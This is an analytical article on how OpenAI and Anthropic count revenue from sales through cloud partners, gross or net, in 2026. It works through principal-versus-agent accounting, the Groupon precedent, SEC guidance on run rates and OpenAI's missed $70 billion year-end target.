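In one of PwC's examples, a website lists a bookshop's books at the bookshop's prices, and the shop ships them. The website is an agent and records only its 5% fee as revenue. In another, a travel company buys airline tickets in advance, has to pay for them even if it can't resell them, and sets its own prices. The travel company is the principal and records the full ticket price because it controls the right to a seat, even though the airline flies the plane.

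None of the indicators is decisive. According to Deloitte, Jonathan Wiggins, an accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned in 2021 that they are neither a checklist nor a substitute for judging control. It also generally doesn't matter whether a company receives the money before or after its partner takes a cut.

When a cloud company sells a developer's model, the revenue the developer records depends on whether the cloud company is an agent or the principal. If the cloud company is an agent, the developer is the principal and records everything the customer pays. If the cloud company is the principal, the developer records only what the cloud company pays it. That revenue is net of the cloud company's share, although the developer is strictly a supplier and not an agent.

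### A $100 sale, counted both ways

Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20, and the developer spends $50 on running the model. (The $20 and the $50 are invented.)

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share, as an expense | $20 | – |
| Other costs | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

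The developer makes $30 either way. The accounting reference site RevenueHub notes that the test is unlikely to change a company's net income, though it can change revenue and profit margins considerably. Counting gross makes a company look bigger but less profitable for its size than counting net does. An investor who values companies by their sales and one who looks at margins could therefore prefer different companies only because of their accounting.

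The difference depends on the partner's share. If the partner keeps a fraction k of what customers pay, then

gross revenue = net revenue / (1 − k).

If a partner keeps 20% of its sales, the gross figure for those sales is 25% larger than the net figure. If it keeps 80%, the gross figure is five times as large. Direct sales are the same on both bases.

### Why two companies can both comply

PwC says a company must judge which method the facts of each arrangement support, and can't simply pick the one it prefers. This is hard to reconcile with Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), which describes OpenAI as seeing net revenue as more accurate. OpenAI may well think so, but it can only count net if its contracts justify it.

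Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the main issue is who controls the client relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. In her view, even companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the arguments they make to the SEC. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore come partly from their contracts and partly from how their accountants read them.

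The known facts suggest that the contracts differ. According to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic treats cloud companies as distribution channels for a service it provides itself, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider when a sale goes through Azure. Microsoft has its own licence to OpenAI's models and products, so it presumably doesn't need OpenAI's help each time it serves an Azure customer. That makes Microsoft look like a principal.

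An outsider would need to see the contracts to apply the test properly. The SEC releases its correspondence with a company as part of the listing process, and Axios expects Anthropic's to include the company's reasons for counting gross. OpenAI's reasons for its own accounting could be released the same way if it goes public.

### OpenAI's arrangements with Microsoft and other clouds

Until April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft each paid the other a share of revenue. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on Azure, OpenAI received about 20 cents of each dollar, according to Patience. (Patience wrote in June as if these payments were continuing, but they had already ended.) OpenAI separately paid Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, and still does, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

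The companies announced new terms on 27 April, which OpenAI (2026) set out in a short statement:

- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company, though they will normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

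Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

OpenAI used to receive about $20 of revenue from a $100 sale on Azure and now receives nothing. If the customer buys directly, OpenAI records $100 of revenue and owes Microsoft $20. A customer who moves from Azure to OpenAI therefore adds $100 to OpenAI's revenue without spending any more on AI. Some of the growth over the summer may have come from such moves, but neither company has said how many customers switched.

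The $50 billion is reportedly net of what partners keep on their own sales, but it is probably not net of the 20% OpenAI owes Microsoft. When OpenAI sells a ChatGPT subscription itself, it is almost certainly the principal, so that 20% should be an expense and not a deduction from revenue. If the 20% applies to all of OpenAI's revenue and the cap doesn't yet limit it, OpenAI has about $40 billion a year left after paying Microsoft.

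The large figures in Microsoft's filings for its business with OpenAI don't measure partner sales, because they count money that OpenAI pays Microsoft. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded that amount from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts the figure for the following quarter at $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was, by coincidence, also $10 billion. A 20% share of that would be only about $2 billion, and most of the rest of what Microsoft recorded is presumably for computing power.

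Less is public about the other cloud companies. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and with Google Cloud before the April announcement, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Such deals can cover buying computing power, selling models or both. Amazon's deal covers sales. Amazon invested in OpenAI and may offer cloud products that run on OpenAI's models, according to a news item published alongside The Information's *How AI Customers Are Lowering Their Anthropic and OpenAI Bills*. How the two companies split the money from these sales is not public.

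### Conflicting reports on what OpenAI counts

Reuters and Axios describe OpenAI's treatment of partner sales differently. Reuters wrote, in a story KSL carried, that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't include revenue from sales through cloud partners such as AWS and Google Cloud. Mills wrote in Axios that OpenAI records its own share of certain partner sales. If a customer pays Amazon $100 and Amazon keeps $20, OpenAI would count nothing under Reuters's description and $80 under Axios's.

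The Axios version fits the accounting rules better. If Amazon pays OpenAI $80 to use its models, that payment is revenue, and OpenAI can't leave it out of its accounts. OpenAI defines its own run rate, so it could leave the payment out of that figure, but nothing in the reports on the $50 billion suggests that it did. Reuters may have meant that OpenAI doesn't count these sales in full. The two reports may also be about different partners, since Axios gave Microsoft as its example in September and Reuters named Amazon and Google.

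The answer affects how plausible it is that counting partner sales in full produced the $70 billion figure. On the Axios version, partners that keep 20% can't explain the gap, because even if all of OpenAI's $50 billion came through them, their full sales would be only $62.5 billion. On the Reuters version, AWS, Google Cloud and any similar partners would have to be selling about $20 billion of OpenAI's models a year. That seems too much for a business that Microsoft's exclusive rights had restricted until April.

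Azure sales could be large enough to account for an addition of $20 billion. The August run rate included perhaps $2 billion to $6 billion of the revenue that OpenAI used to receive from Microsoft. If OpenAI received 20 cents of each dollar, customers would have been paying Microsoft $10 billion to $30 billion a year for OpenAI's models. The range is rough because both the Azure estimate and the 20 cents are uncertain, but $20 billion is in the middle of it.

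Adding those sales to OpenAI's revenue would still be hard to defend. A principal must be able to obtain substantially all the remaining benefits of what it sells, and since April OpenAI has received no share of what Azure customers pay. A $70 billion figure calculated this way could be a fair estimate of what customers spend on OpenAI's models, useful for gauging demand. But it would include billions of dollars that belong to Microsoft, so it wouldn't be OpenAI's revenue even on a gross basis.

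### Groupon's change from gross to net

Groupon, a website that sold discount vouchers for restaurants, spas and other local businesses, had to switch from reporting gross revenue to reporting net revenue in 2011, while preparing to go public. Its first registration statement, filed that June, showed 2010 revenue of $713 million and a net loss of $413 million (Primack, 2011, *No discount*). That revenue included money Groupon owed to the businesses that honoured the vouchers.

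The SEC's staff raised questions about the accounts that summer. In a letter to the SEC on 6 September, Groupon (2011) proposed an income statement that started with everything customers had paid, which it called gross billings, and subtracted the merchants' share to get net revenue. The company's lawyers acknowledged that this layout didn't precisely follow the accounting standard of the time, a predecessor of ASC 606, but argued that the daily-deal business was new enough to justify some deviation. They also offered a more conventional version that started with net revenue and gave gross billings in brackets.

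On 23 September 2011, Groupon filed revised accounts that reported net revenue. It made the change to "correct for an error", according to CNNMoney (2011). The figures below come from that article, Groupon's letter and the Associated Press (2011).

| Period | Revenue before | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $713.4 million | $312.9 million |
| Second quarter of 2011 | $878 million | $392.6 million |
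| First half of 2011 | $1.5 billion | $688.1 million |

Revenue for 2010 fell by 56%, but the net loss for that year stayed at $413 million. As a result, the loss per dollar of revenue rose from 58 cents to $1.32.

Groupon's growth also looked much the same on either basis. From the first half of 2010 to the first half of 2011, gross billings rose from $135.8 million to $1,597.4 million and net revenue from $58.9 million to $688.1 million, so both grew almost twelvefold. The rates were close because merchants received about 57% of billings in both periods. If partners' terms and their part of total sales are stable, growth rates are safer to compare across companies than revenue totals. OpenAI's terms with Microsoft changed in 2026, so its growth rates need more care.

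Groupon is a limited precedent because it was correcting an error, while Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both follow GAAP. Groupon's merchants also received more than half of what customers paid, so the switch to net revenue had an unusually large effect. A company whose partners keep 20% would lose at most a fifth of its reported revenue by making the same switch.

But Groupon had reported its gross figures in a registration statement, which includes audited accounts, and still changed them within four months. Anthropic warns on the cover of its preliminary prospectus that the information is incomplete and may change.

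### What the SEC expects of company-defined measures

A listed company may publish measures that it defines itself, such as a run rate. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis* (Federal Register, 2020) sets out what should accompany them. Its examples of such measures include sales per square foot and average revenue per user. Run rate isn't among them, but the list is explicitly incomplete. The guidance is based on an existing rule that a company must add any further material information investors need so that they aren't misled.

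The SEC generally expects a company to define the measure clearly and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. The company should also consider whether it has to disclose the estimates and assumptions behind the number, and whether its internal controls keep the measure accurate and consistent. If it changes its method, it should consider explaining what changed, why, and how the change affects current and earlier figures. If the change is big, it may need to recalculate the earlier figures.

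OpenAI is private, so it doesn't have to follow this guidance when it talks to investors. If it had been listed, investors could have expected it to say whether the $50 billion was based on all of September or only its last days, how much projected usage it included, and why the August figure contained old Azure revenue. They could perhaps also have expected an August figure without that revenue.

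The SEC doesn't prescribe a formula for run rate, even for listed companies. Much of its guidance lists things a company "should consider", so two companies could follow it and still calculate run rate differently, although readers would be able to see how. Stricter rules apply when a company adjusts a figure from its accounts, for example by restating net revenue as gross. Regulation G would require it to publish the recorded revenue next to the adjusted figure and show how it got from one to the other.

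## Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic on one basis

Anthropic has recorded more revenue than OpenAI in every quarter since the spring of 2026, and accounting explains only a small part of its lead. Anthropic's run rate is fairly easy to convert to a net figure because Reuters has estimated what the company pays its partners. It is much harder to convert OpenAI's to a gross figure, since the result depends almost entirely on how much Microsoft sells.

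### What Anthropic records and what it pays its partners

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Anthropic then recorded $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and $11.555 billion in the second quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, and Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives the exact figure as $16.956 billion. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, compared with growth of 144% the quarter before.

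Almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies. Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relays Reuters' findings, sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of revenue, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for those sales, or 16 cents per dollar. In the first half of 2026, cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

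Anthropic counts the full price of sales through partners as revenue and books the partners' cut under "sales, marketing and partner" costs. It justifies this by saying it is the principal in these sales, because it sets the price and delivers the service.

### Anthropic on a net basis

If a share s of gross revenue comes through partners, and they keep a fraction k of it, then

net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − s × k).

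Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July. With half of it coming through partners who keep 16%, the net figure is

65 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.16) = 59.8,

or about $60 billion. This calculation assumes that the 2025 fee still applied in July 2026. The 16% is also an average for Amazon and Google only, while Microsoft now sells Anthropic's models too. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact fee. If partners kept 32%, Anthropic would still have about $55 billion, and they would have to keep 46% to bring it down to OpenAI's $50 billion.

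The first reports of OpenAI's $70 billion compared a September figure with Anthropic's July one, which made OpenAI look better than it should have. Anthropic kept growing in August and September, and its recorded revenue suggests roughly how much. A run rate of $65 billion means about $5.4 billion in July. To reach $16.956 billion for the quarter, sales then had to grow by about 4% a month, to $5.9 billion in September. That is about $71 billion a year, or $65 billion net. If Anthropic only reached the $65 billion pace at the end of July, the annual rate for September would be a few billion higher.

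| Annualized revenue | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, September (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | See below | $65 billion | About $71 billion |
| Net | Just under $50 billion | About $60 billion | About $65 billion |

So even if the $70 billion was a sound gross figure, OpenAI was only about level with Anthropic in September.

Anthropic's run rate kept rising, and Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion at the end of October. Sources told Reuters that it was set to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. These figures need more caution than OpenAI's in one respect, because customers who pay by use supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. OpenAI still gets about half of its revenue from consumers, many of them on monthly subscriptions.

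### OpenAI on a gross basis

A partner's cut similar to Anthropic's 16% fee can't explain the $20 billion gap. Dividing the gap by 16% gives $125 billion in required partner sales, well above OpenAI's $50 billion run rate. Readers of the Reuters story that KSL carried could easily conclude otherwise, because it mentions the fee soon after it discusses the gap.

The table applies this to a gap of $18 billion to $20 billion. The last column shows how much of those sales would already be in OpenAI's $50 billion.

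| Partner's share of each sale | Partner sales needed per year | Already in OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 16%, as for Anthropic | $113 billion to $125 billion | $95 billion to $105 billion |
| 80%, roughly Microsoft's share until April | $23 billion to $25 billion | About $5 billion |
| 100%, Microsoft's share since April | $18 billion to $20 billion | Nothing |

The first row is impossible, because OpenAI would have to be receiving about twice its run rate from partners. If OpenAI sold half of its services through partners on Anthropic's terms, its gross run rate would be about $54 billion. Its actual figure on those terms would probably be lower, since it had few cloud partners other than Microsoft before April. Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on OpenAI's models through Amazon, which keeps 16%. (Both numbers are hypothetical for OpenAI.) Counting those sales in full would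 add $1.6 billion to OpenAI's run rate.

Reaching $70 billion therefore requires adding large sales of which OpenAI records little or nothing. Only the Azure sales, at roughly $10 billion to $30 billion a year, seem big enough. But adding them wouldn't really apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI, even though Mills cites sources who describe the $70 billion that way. Anthropic counts sales in full when it considers itself the principal, and Microsoft is probably the principal in the Azure sales. Applying Anthropic's policy strictly to OpenAI's contracts would probably give a figure much closer to $50 billion than to $70 billion.

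Knowing how much customers paid Microsoft for OpenAI's models in September would do the most to settle the question. If they paid about $1.7 billion, or $20 billion annualized, the gross-up was at least correct as a measure of customer spending. If they paid $500 million, the $70 billion figure was wrong on any basis. It would also help to know how much customers paid Amazon and other cloud companies for OpenAI's models, how much of that OpenAI received, and whether it recorded those sales gross or net.

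### Recorded revenue

Quarterly revenue is a better basis for comparison than run rates, because it doesn't depend on how each company annualizes. The table is in billions of dollars. Its last column deducts 7.8% from Anthropic's revenue, on the assumption that partners supplied 48% of that revenue and kept 16.25% of what they supplied (the $351 million divided by $2.16 billion).

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, net of partner fees |
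|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Second | 6.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Third | 10.0 | 17.0 | 15.6 |

Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter, both as recorded and after partner fees. In the third quarter it was 70% higher as recorded and 56% higher after fees. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) compares OpenAI's $10 billion with Anthropic's $17 billion and warns that the two companies count partner sales differently. The warning is correct, but the fees account for only about $1.3 billion of the $7 billion difference.

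No realistic partner fee would put OpenAI ahead. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have fallen to OpenAI's level only if its partners had kept about 85% of what they sold. Even if all of Anthropic's sales had gone through partners, a 16% fee would have left it with more than $14 billion.

Leaving out Anthropic's partner sales altogether would put it behind OpenAI. If those sales are 48% of its third-quarter revenue, excluding them removes about $8.1 billion and leaves $8.8 billion in direct sales, less than OpenAI's $10 billion. But this would discard billions of dollars that Anthropic earned. OpenAI's figure excludes Azure sales because OpenAI gets no share of them, while Anthropic keeps about 84 cents of each dollar of sales through Amazon and Google. The adjustment does suggest that OpenAI may sell more directly to customers than Anthropic does, which is useful for judging how much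 each company depends on its partners.

Adding Azure sales to OpenAI's revenue could also put it ahead of Anthropic for the third quarter, but only if those sales are near the top of the estimated range. OpenAI would need another $7 billion for the quarter, or $28 billion a year. It would have needed less in September alone because it was growing faster than Anthropic. Adding the estimated $10 billion to $30 billion of annual Azure sales to OpenAI's run rate gives $60 billion to $80 billion, compared with Anthropic's $71 billion. Customers may therefore have been spending about as much on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's by the end of September, even though Anthropic's revenue was much higher. The estimate of Azure sales is too rough to show which was ahead.

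Subtracting the 20% of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft would widen Anthropic's lead. If the 20% applied to all of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, OpenAI kept about $8 billion, compared with Anthropic's $15.6 billion. Both kinds of payment reduce the money available for everything else, though Amazon and Google earn their fees only on sales they make, while Microsoft gets its share whoever makes the sale.

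### The companies' arguments over method

In April 2026, months before the $70 billion figure appeared, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic was overstating its run rate by about $8 billion, according to Gizmodo. Among other things, she objected to Anthropic "grossing up" its revenue-sharing agreements with Amazon and Google. Bloomberg had just reported Anthropic's run rate as more than $30 billion. Subtracting $8 billion from $30 billion leaves $22 billion, slightly less than OpenAI's run rate of about $24 billion at the time.

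The fees that Reuters later found in the draft prospectus don't support the $8 billion figure. If 48% of the $30 billion came through partners and they kept 16% of that, their share was about $2.3 billion. Anthropic would have had almost $28 billion net, still more than OpenAI. Even if all $30 billion had come through partners, their share would have been only $4.8 billion. With 48% of sales, partners would have had to keep more than half of each sale to reach $8 billion. Dresser may have been assuming higher fees, or part of the $8 billion may have come from other objections. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observes that such figures are easy to attack because private companies' methods are opaque.

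A vaguer version of the charge holds up better. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting treatment inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Partner fees do come to about $5 billion a year on a run rate of $65 billion. The effect on recorded revenue was smaller, at $351 million for 2025 and, by the same calculation as in the table, about $1.3 billion for the first half of 2026. "Inflated" is also a strong word for a method that accounting rules may well require. Anthropic replied that it follows established standards and records gross revenue because it is the principal. It didn't criticize OpenAI's method.

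The main argument for counting gross revenue is that Anthropic sets the prices and provides the service in these sales, and has direct contracts with at least some of the customers. According to the draft prospectus, customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic warned investors that disputes or delays in collecting this money could hurt its cash flow even where it has a contract with the customer. This arrangement makes the cloud companies look more like agents, though an outsider would need to see the contracts to be sure. Gross revenue is also the better measure of demand, because it shows what customers are willing to pay, whichever way they buy.

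OpenAI argues that net counting gives a more accurate picture of what a company earns. The 16 cents that Amazon keeps can't go towards Anthropic's computing power or salaries. An investor who values companies by their gross revenue may also pay for money that goes to their partners. At 20 times revenue (a hypothetical multiple), $5 billion of partner fees would add $100 billion to Anthropic's valuation. Gross revenue can also hide a shift towards a costlier channel. If a customer moves from buying directly to buying through Amazon, Anthropic's recorded revenue stays the same even though it now pays a fee.

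That last problem has been small so far. The share of sales through Amazon and Google rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. If partner fees were 16% of those sales throughout, they rose from about 2% of revenue to about 8%, while revenue grew more than a hundredfold.

Patience considers both companies' accounting defensible and describes the transactions as economically similar, but they seem less similar than that. Anthropic keeps about 84 cents of each dollar that a customer spends through a cloud company, while OpenAI used to get about 20 cents from Microsoft. A company that gives up four-fifths of the price has probably left much more of the work, and perhaps the cost of running the models, to its partner. Accountants could reasonably treat the two arrangements differently, and that wouldn't mean either company was exaggerating.

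OpenAI may itself soon have to defend gross counting. According to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), Dresser's April memo also called demand through the new Amazon partnership "frankly staggering" and said OpenAI wanted to make it a "scaled distribution channel". Anthropic describes its cloud partners in much the same way. If OpenAI sets the price and delivers the service when Amazon sells its models, it would probably have to record the full amount under the accounting rules. It may already do so for some partner sales, since Mills reports only that OpenAI counts its own share of "certain" ones. As sales through Amazon grow, OpenAI's revenue could become a mixture of gross and net, and an investor would need to know the size of each part before comparing the total with Anthropic's.

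## Testing the target of $70 billion by year-end

OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue would reach $70 billion or more by the end of 2026. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, so OpenAI will very probably miss the target.

### The forecast and the growth it required

Bloomberg reported the forecast on 9 October, the day after the FT published the $50 billion figure. According to Dina, Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI had shared the forecast with investors in talks over its latest funding round, and that enterprise growth was driving most of it. *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎* (杨, 2026) gives the same account and adds that OpenAI also shared the September figure in those talks.

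The forecast of $70 billion by year-end is easy to confuse with the $70 billion that Axios reported in September, which was revenue OpenAI supposedly had already. OpenAI gave the forecast together with the $50 billion figure, so both are probably net of the partners' share, though no outlet has reported this.

Going from $50 billion to $70 billion requires growth of 40%, a figure that made the headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI's Revenue in September Was Lower Than Previously Reported* (2026). Spread evenly over three months, that is

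(70 / 50)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.12,

or about 12% a month. The table compares this path with the 21% a month of the third quarter. Both paths are calculations, and OpenAI may have expected growth to be less even.

| End of | Path to $70 billion (12% a month) | Third-quarter pace (21% a month) | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $50 billion | $50 billion | Just under $50 billion |
| October | $56 billion | $60 billion | – |
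| November | $63 billion | $73 billion | About $50 billion |
| December | $70 billion | $89 billion | – |

In October the target looked fairly cautious, because it required only a little more than half the monthly percentage growth of the summer. It was less cautious in dollars, because OpenAI had to add $20 billion to its run rate in three months, almost as much as the roughly $22 billion it had added in the third quarter.

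Enterprise customers probably supplied $25 billion to $29 billion of the run rate at the end of September, or 50% to 58%. Bloomberg's sources said only that their share of the $20 billion increase was most of it. If that share were three-quarters, enterprise revenue would have to grow by 52% to 60% in the fourth quarter, about half the 107% growth of the third quarter. All other revenue would have to grow by 20% to 24%.

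### The run rate at the end of November

On 3 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. According to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, one of the Journal's sources said this was about 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) puts the gap at "nearly 20%". Its headline is wrong to say that OpenAI unveiled the targets, because the information came from the Journal's anonymous sources.

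The internal outlook can be estimated from the size of the gap. If $50 billion is 20% below it, the outlook was

50 / (1 − 0.2) = 62.5,

or $62.5 billion. That is almost exactly where the path to $70 billion would have put OpenAI at the end of November. It suggests that the company's internal plan matched what it told investors, and that the source was comparing November's run rate with the plan for November. This is an inference, since none of these reports gives the outlook in dollars.

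"Outlook for the quarter" could also mean the run rate that OpenAI expected at the end of December. In that case, the company expected only about $62 billion internally while telling investors $70 billion or more, which would be much more serious than missing a target. The first reading seems likelier, because the numbers fit it so well and there is little reason to measure November against a goal for December. But the 20% is a round number from one person. If the true gap was 18%, the outlook was $61 billion.

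A flat run rate doesn't quite prove that monthly sales were flat. OpenAI's run rate includes projected usage, which the company bases on recent usage data, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). If that projection assumed fast growth in September and little in November, sales could have risen somewhat while the run rate stayed flat. Based on the third-quarter accounts, September's figure could include only a few billion dollars of projected growth, so the hidden rise would be about 6% at most, compared with the 25% rise that the path to $70 billion required by the end of November.

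The stall will hardly show in OpenAI's next quarterly revenue. At a steady $50 billion a year, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, because sales were much lower in July and August. Readers may therefore see headlines early next year about 25% growth, even if monthly revenue hasn't grown since September. On the path to $70 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would have been about $14.9 billion.

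OpenAI's projection of about $35 billion in revenue for 2026 also fits a flat run rate. The first three quarters brought in about $22.4 billion, which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter. Growth to a $70 billion run rate by year-end would have brought the year's revenue to about $37 billion. So either OpenAI made the $35 billion projection after growth had stalled, or it was more cautious about the year's revenue than about the run rate.

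### Why growth stalled

The Journal's sources blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as the company had expected, according to 박. Forlini reports that several early testers said publicly that they didn't like the model. One "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was impressed by how well OpenAI's software can operate a computer.

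A few testers' opinions can't explain a shortfall of more than $12 billion. The dates don't fit well either, because GPT-6.2 came out in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*) and can't have held back sales in October. The reports give no run rate for the end of October, so revenue may have grown that month and then fallen back when customers tried the new model and left, or it may have been flat throughout. If it was flat, something else must have stopped the growth before GPT-6.2 came out.

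Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's growth depends on its releases. The company told investors over the summer that growth had picked up after it launched a batch of new models in July, according to 龙 in *业绩暴雷后紧急“灭火”，OpenAI CFO全员会表态*. If good models caused that faster growth, a disappointing one could plausibly fail to sustain it, especially among API customers, who can switch quickly.

Forlini also mentions competition from Google and Amazon. Google's Neon model has been gaining market share, according to data from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. But Neon came out in late November and Amazon's Ergo in December, too late to explain much. Competition from Anthropic is a more likely explanation, because Anthropic's run rate kept rising quickly in October. Demand for AI models was evidently still growing, so new spending probably went to a competitor instead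 of OpenAI.

In the statements that Forlini and Landymore quote, OpenAI did not dispute the $50 billion or repeat the $70 billion target. It said that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", that it saw significant new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity, and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. As far as anyone can tell, the run rate did double, but that happened before the stall.

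Advertising is growing fast. OpenAI announced around the end of August that its ads had reached an annualized $1 billion, as Battelle (2026) discusses in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*. After Cyber Monday they were at $3 billion. That $2 billion increase in three months is a tenth of the increase OpenAI needed from all its businesses together. If the total run rate didn't change, revenue from the rest of the company may have shrunk a little between September and November, but the totals are too heavily rounded to be sure.

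### Earlier targets

The Journal reported in April that OpenAI was missing its targets. The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* lists the main targets it missed. OpenAI wanted a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 but had only 900 million by February 2026. It also missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 as it lost ground to Google's Gemini among consumers and to Anthropic in coding and enterprise sales.

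The user target was ambitious, and OpenAI came within about 10% of it after growing 125% in a year. The revenue misses are harder to assess because The Next Web doesn't give their size. OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait" and said its business was "firing on all cylinders", but The Next Web points out that this didn't answer the specific claims. Revenue then grew only 18% in the second quarter, which made the Journal's account look about right.

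In the spring OpenAI also expected advertising to generate $2.5 billion in 2026. Whether it meets this forecast depends on whether the figure meant actual revenue or a year-end run rate. The run rate for ads reached $100 million within six weeks of their launch in February, then $1 billion by about the end of August and $2 billion before the holidays. If it stays at $3 billion throughout December, and grew by a steady percentage between those dates, actual advertising revenue for 2026 will be about $0.8 billion, roughly two-thirds below the forecast. If the $2.5 billion was a year-end run rate, OpenAI has already beaten it. The Next Web's wording, that ads would "generate" the money this year, suggests actual revenue.

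OpenAI's reports of past growth have been more reliable than its forecasts. In mid-August, for example, Friar told staff that revenue had grown 35%. The meeting was reportedly an attempt to calm staff after the weak second quarter and a series of executive departures, so OpenAI had a reason to choose flattering numbers. Still, growth for the full quarter was more than twice that, and recorded revenue confirmed it. OpenAI has also beaten at least one forecast, with enterprise revenue overtaking consumer revenue months early.

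This sample is small and probably biased toward misses, because employees and investors are more likely to tell reporters about a target the company missed than about one it met.

### How to judge such a forecast

In October, a reader of the $70 billion forecast could have asked what the number measured, when and why OpenAI made it, and how earlier forecasts had turned out, even though they could not have known that growth was about to stall.

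The forecast was for a run rate, which is easier to reach than the same pace of recorded revenue because one strong month, or even one strong week, can be enough. Mills notes that public-market investors prefer actual revenue. If OpenAI had forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion, which is roughly what the path to $70 billion implies, a good last week of December would have made little difference. A forecast also has to use the same definition as the figure it starts from. OpenAI could reach $70 billion much sooner by counting what customers pay Microsoft for OpenAI's models, but that growth would come from a change of method.

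OpenAI made the forecast right after its best quarter of the year and before it released GPT-6.2. Forecasts made at such times tend to assume that recent growth will continue, though more slowly. This one could go badly wrong even though it covered only three months, because OpenAI's growth had been so uneven in 2026.

OpenAI also had a reason to forecast high, because it was asking investors for money and a higher forecast could support a higher price. Rao described the target as an attempt to reassure investors. That may explain why it appeared in the press a day after the FT's story, but OpenAI had put it forward in private talks, possibly before anyone needed reassuring. If the internal outlook really was about $62.5 billion for the end of November, OpenAI believed its forecast and was wrong, rather than inflating it for investors. In that case, investors should worry less about OpenAI's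 honesty than about its ability to predict its own sales.

The missed targets reported in April were another reason to doubt that OpenAI would reach $70 billion, though not a strong one by October. OpenAI had just had an excellent quarter, and a reader who dismissed every forecast because of those misses would have badly underestimated its summer results. It would have been reasonable to treat $70 billion as what OpenAI could reach if nothing went wrong, and to plan for less.

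### What December would have to bring

To meet the target, OpenAI would have to raise its run rate 40% in December, growth it had planned to achieve over three months. A 40% rise is almost twice the monthly growth of the third quarter, and would take monthly sales from about $4.2 billion to $5.8 billion. The run rate rose by a little over 20% in July, when OpenAI launched the models that started the summer's growth.

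None of OpenAI's businesses looks able to supply the missing $20 billion. The calculations below assume that one business supplies the full amount, and that enterprise customers still account for half of the run rate.

| Source of the extra $20 billion | What it would take in December |
|---|---|
| Enterprise customers | Growth of 80%, from $25 billion to $45 billion |
| Consumer subscriptions at $20 a month | About 83 million new subscribers, on top of the 100 million or so in November |
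| Advertising | Growth from $3 billion to $23 billion |

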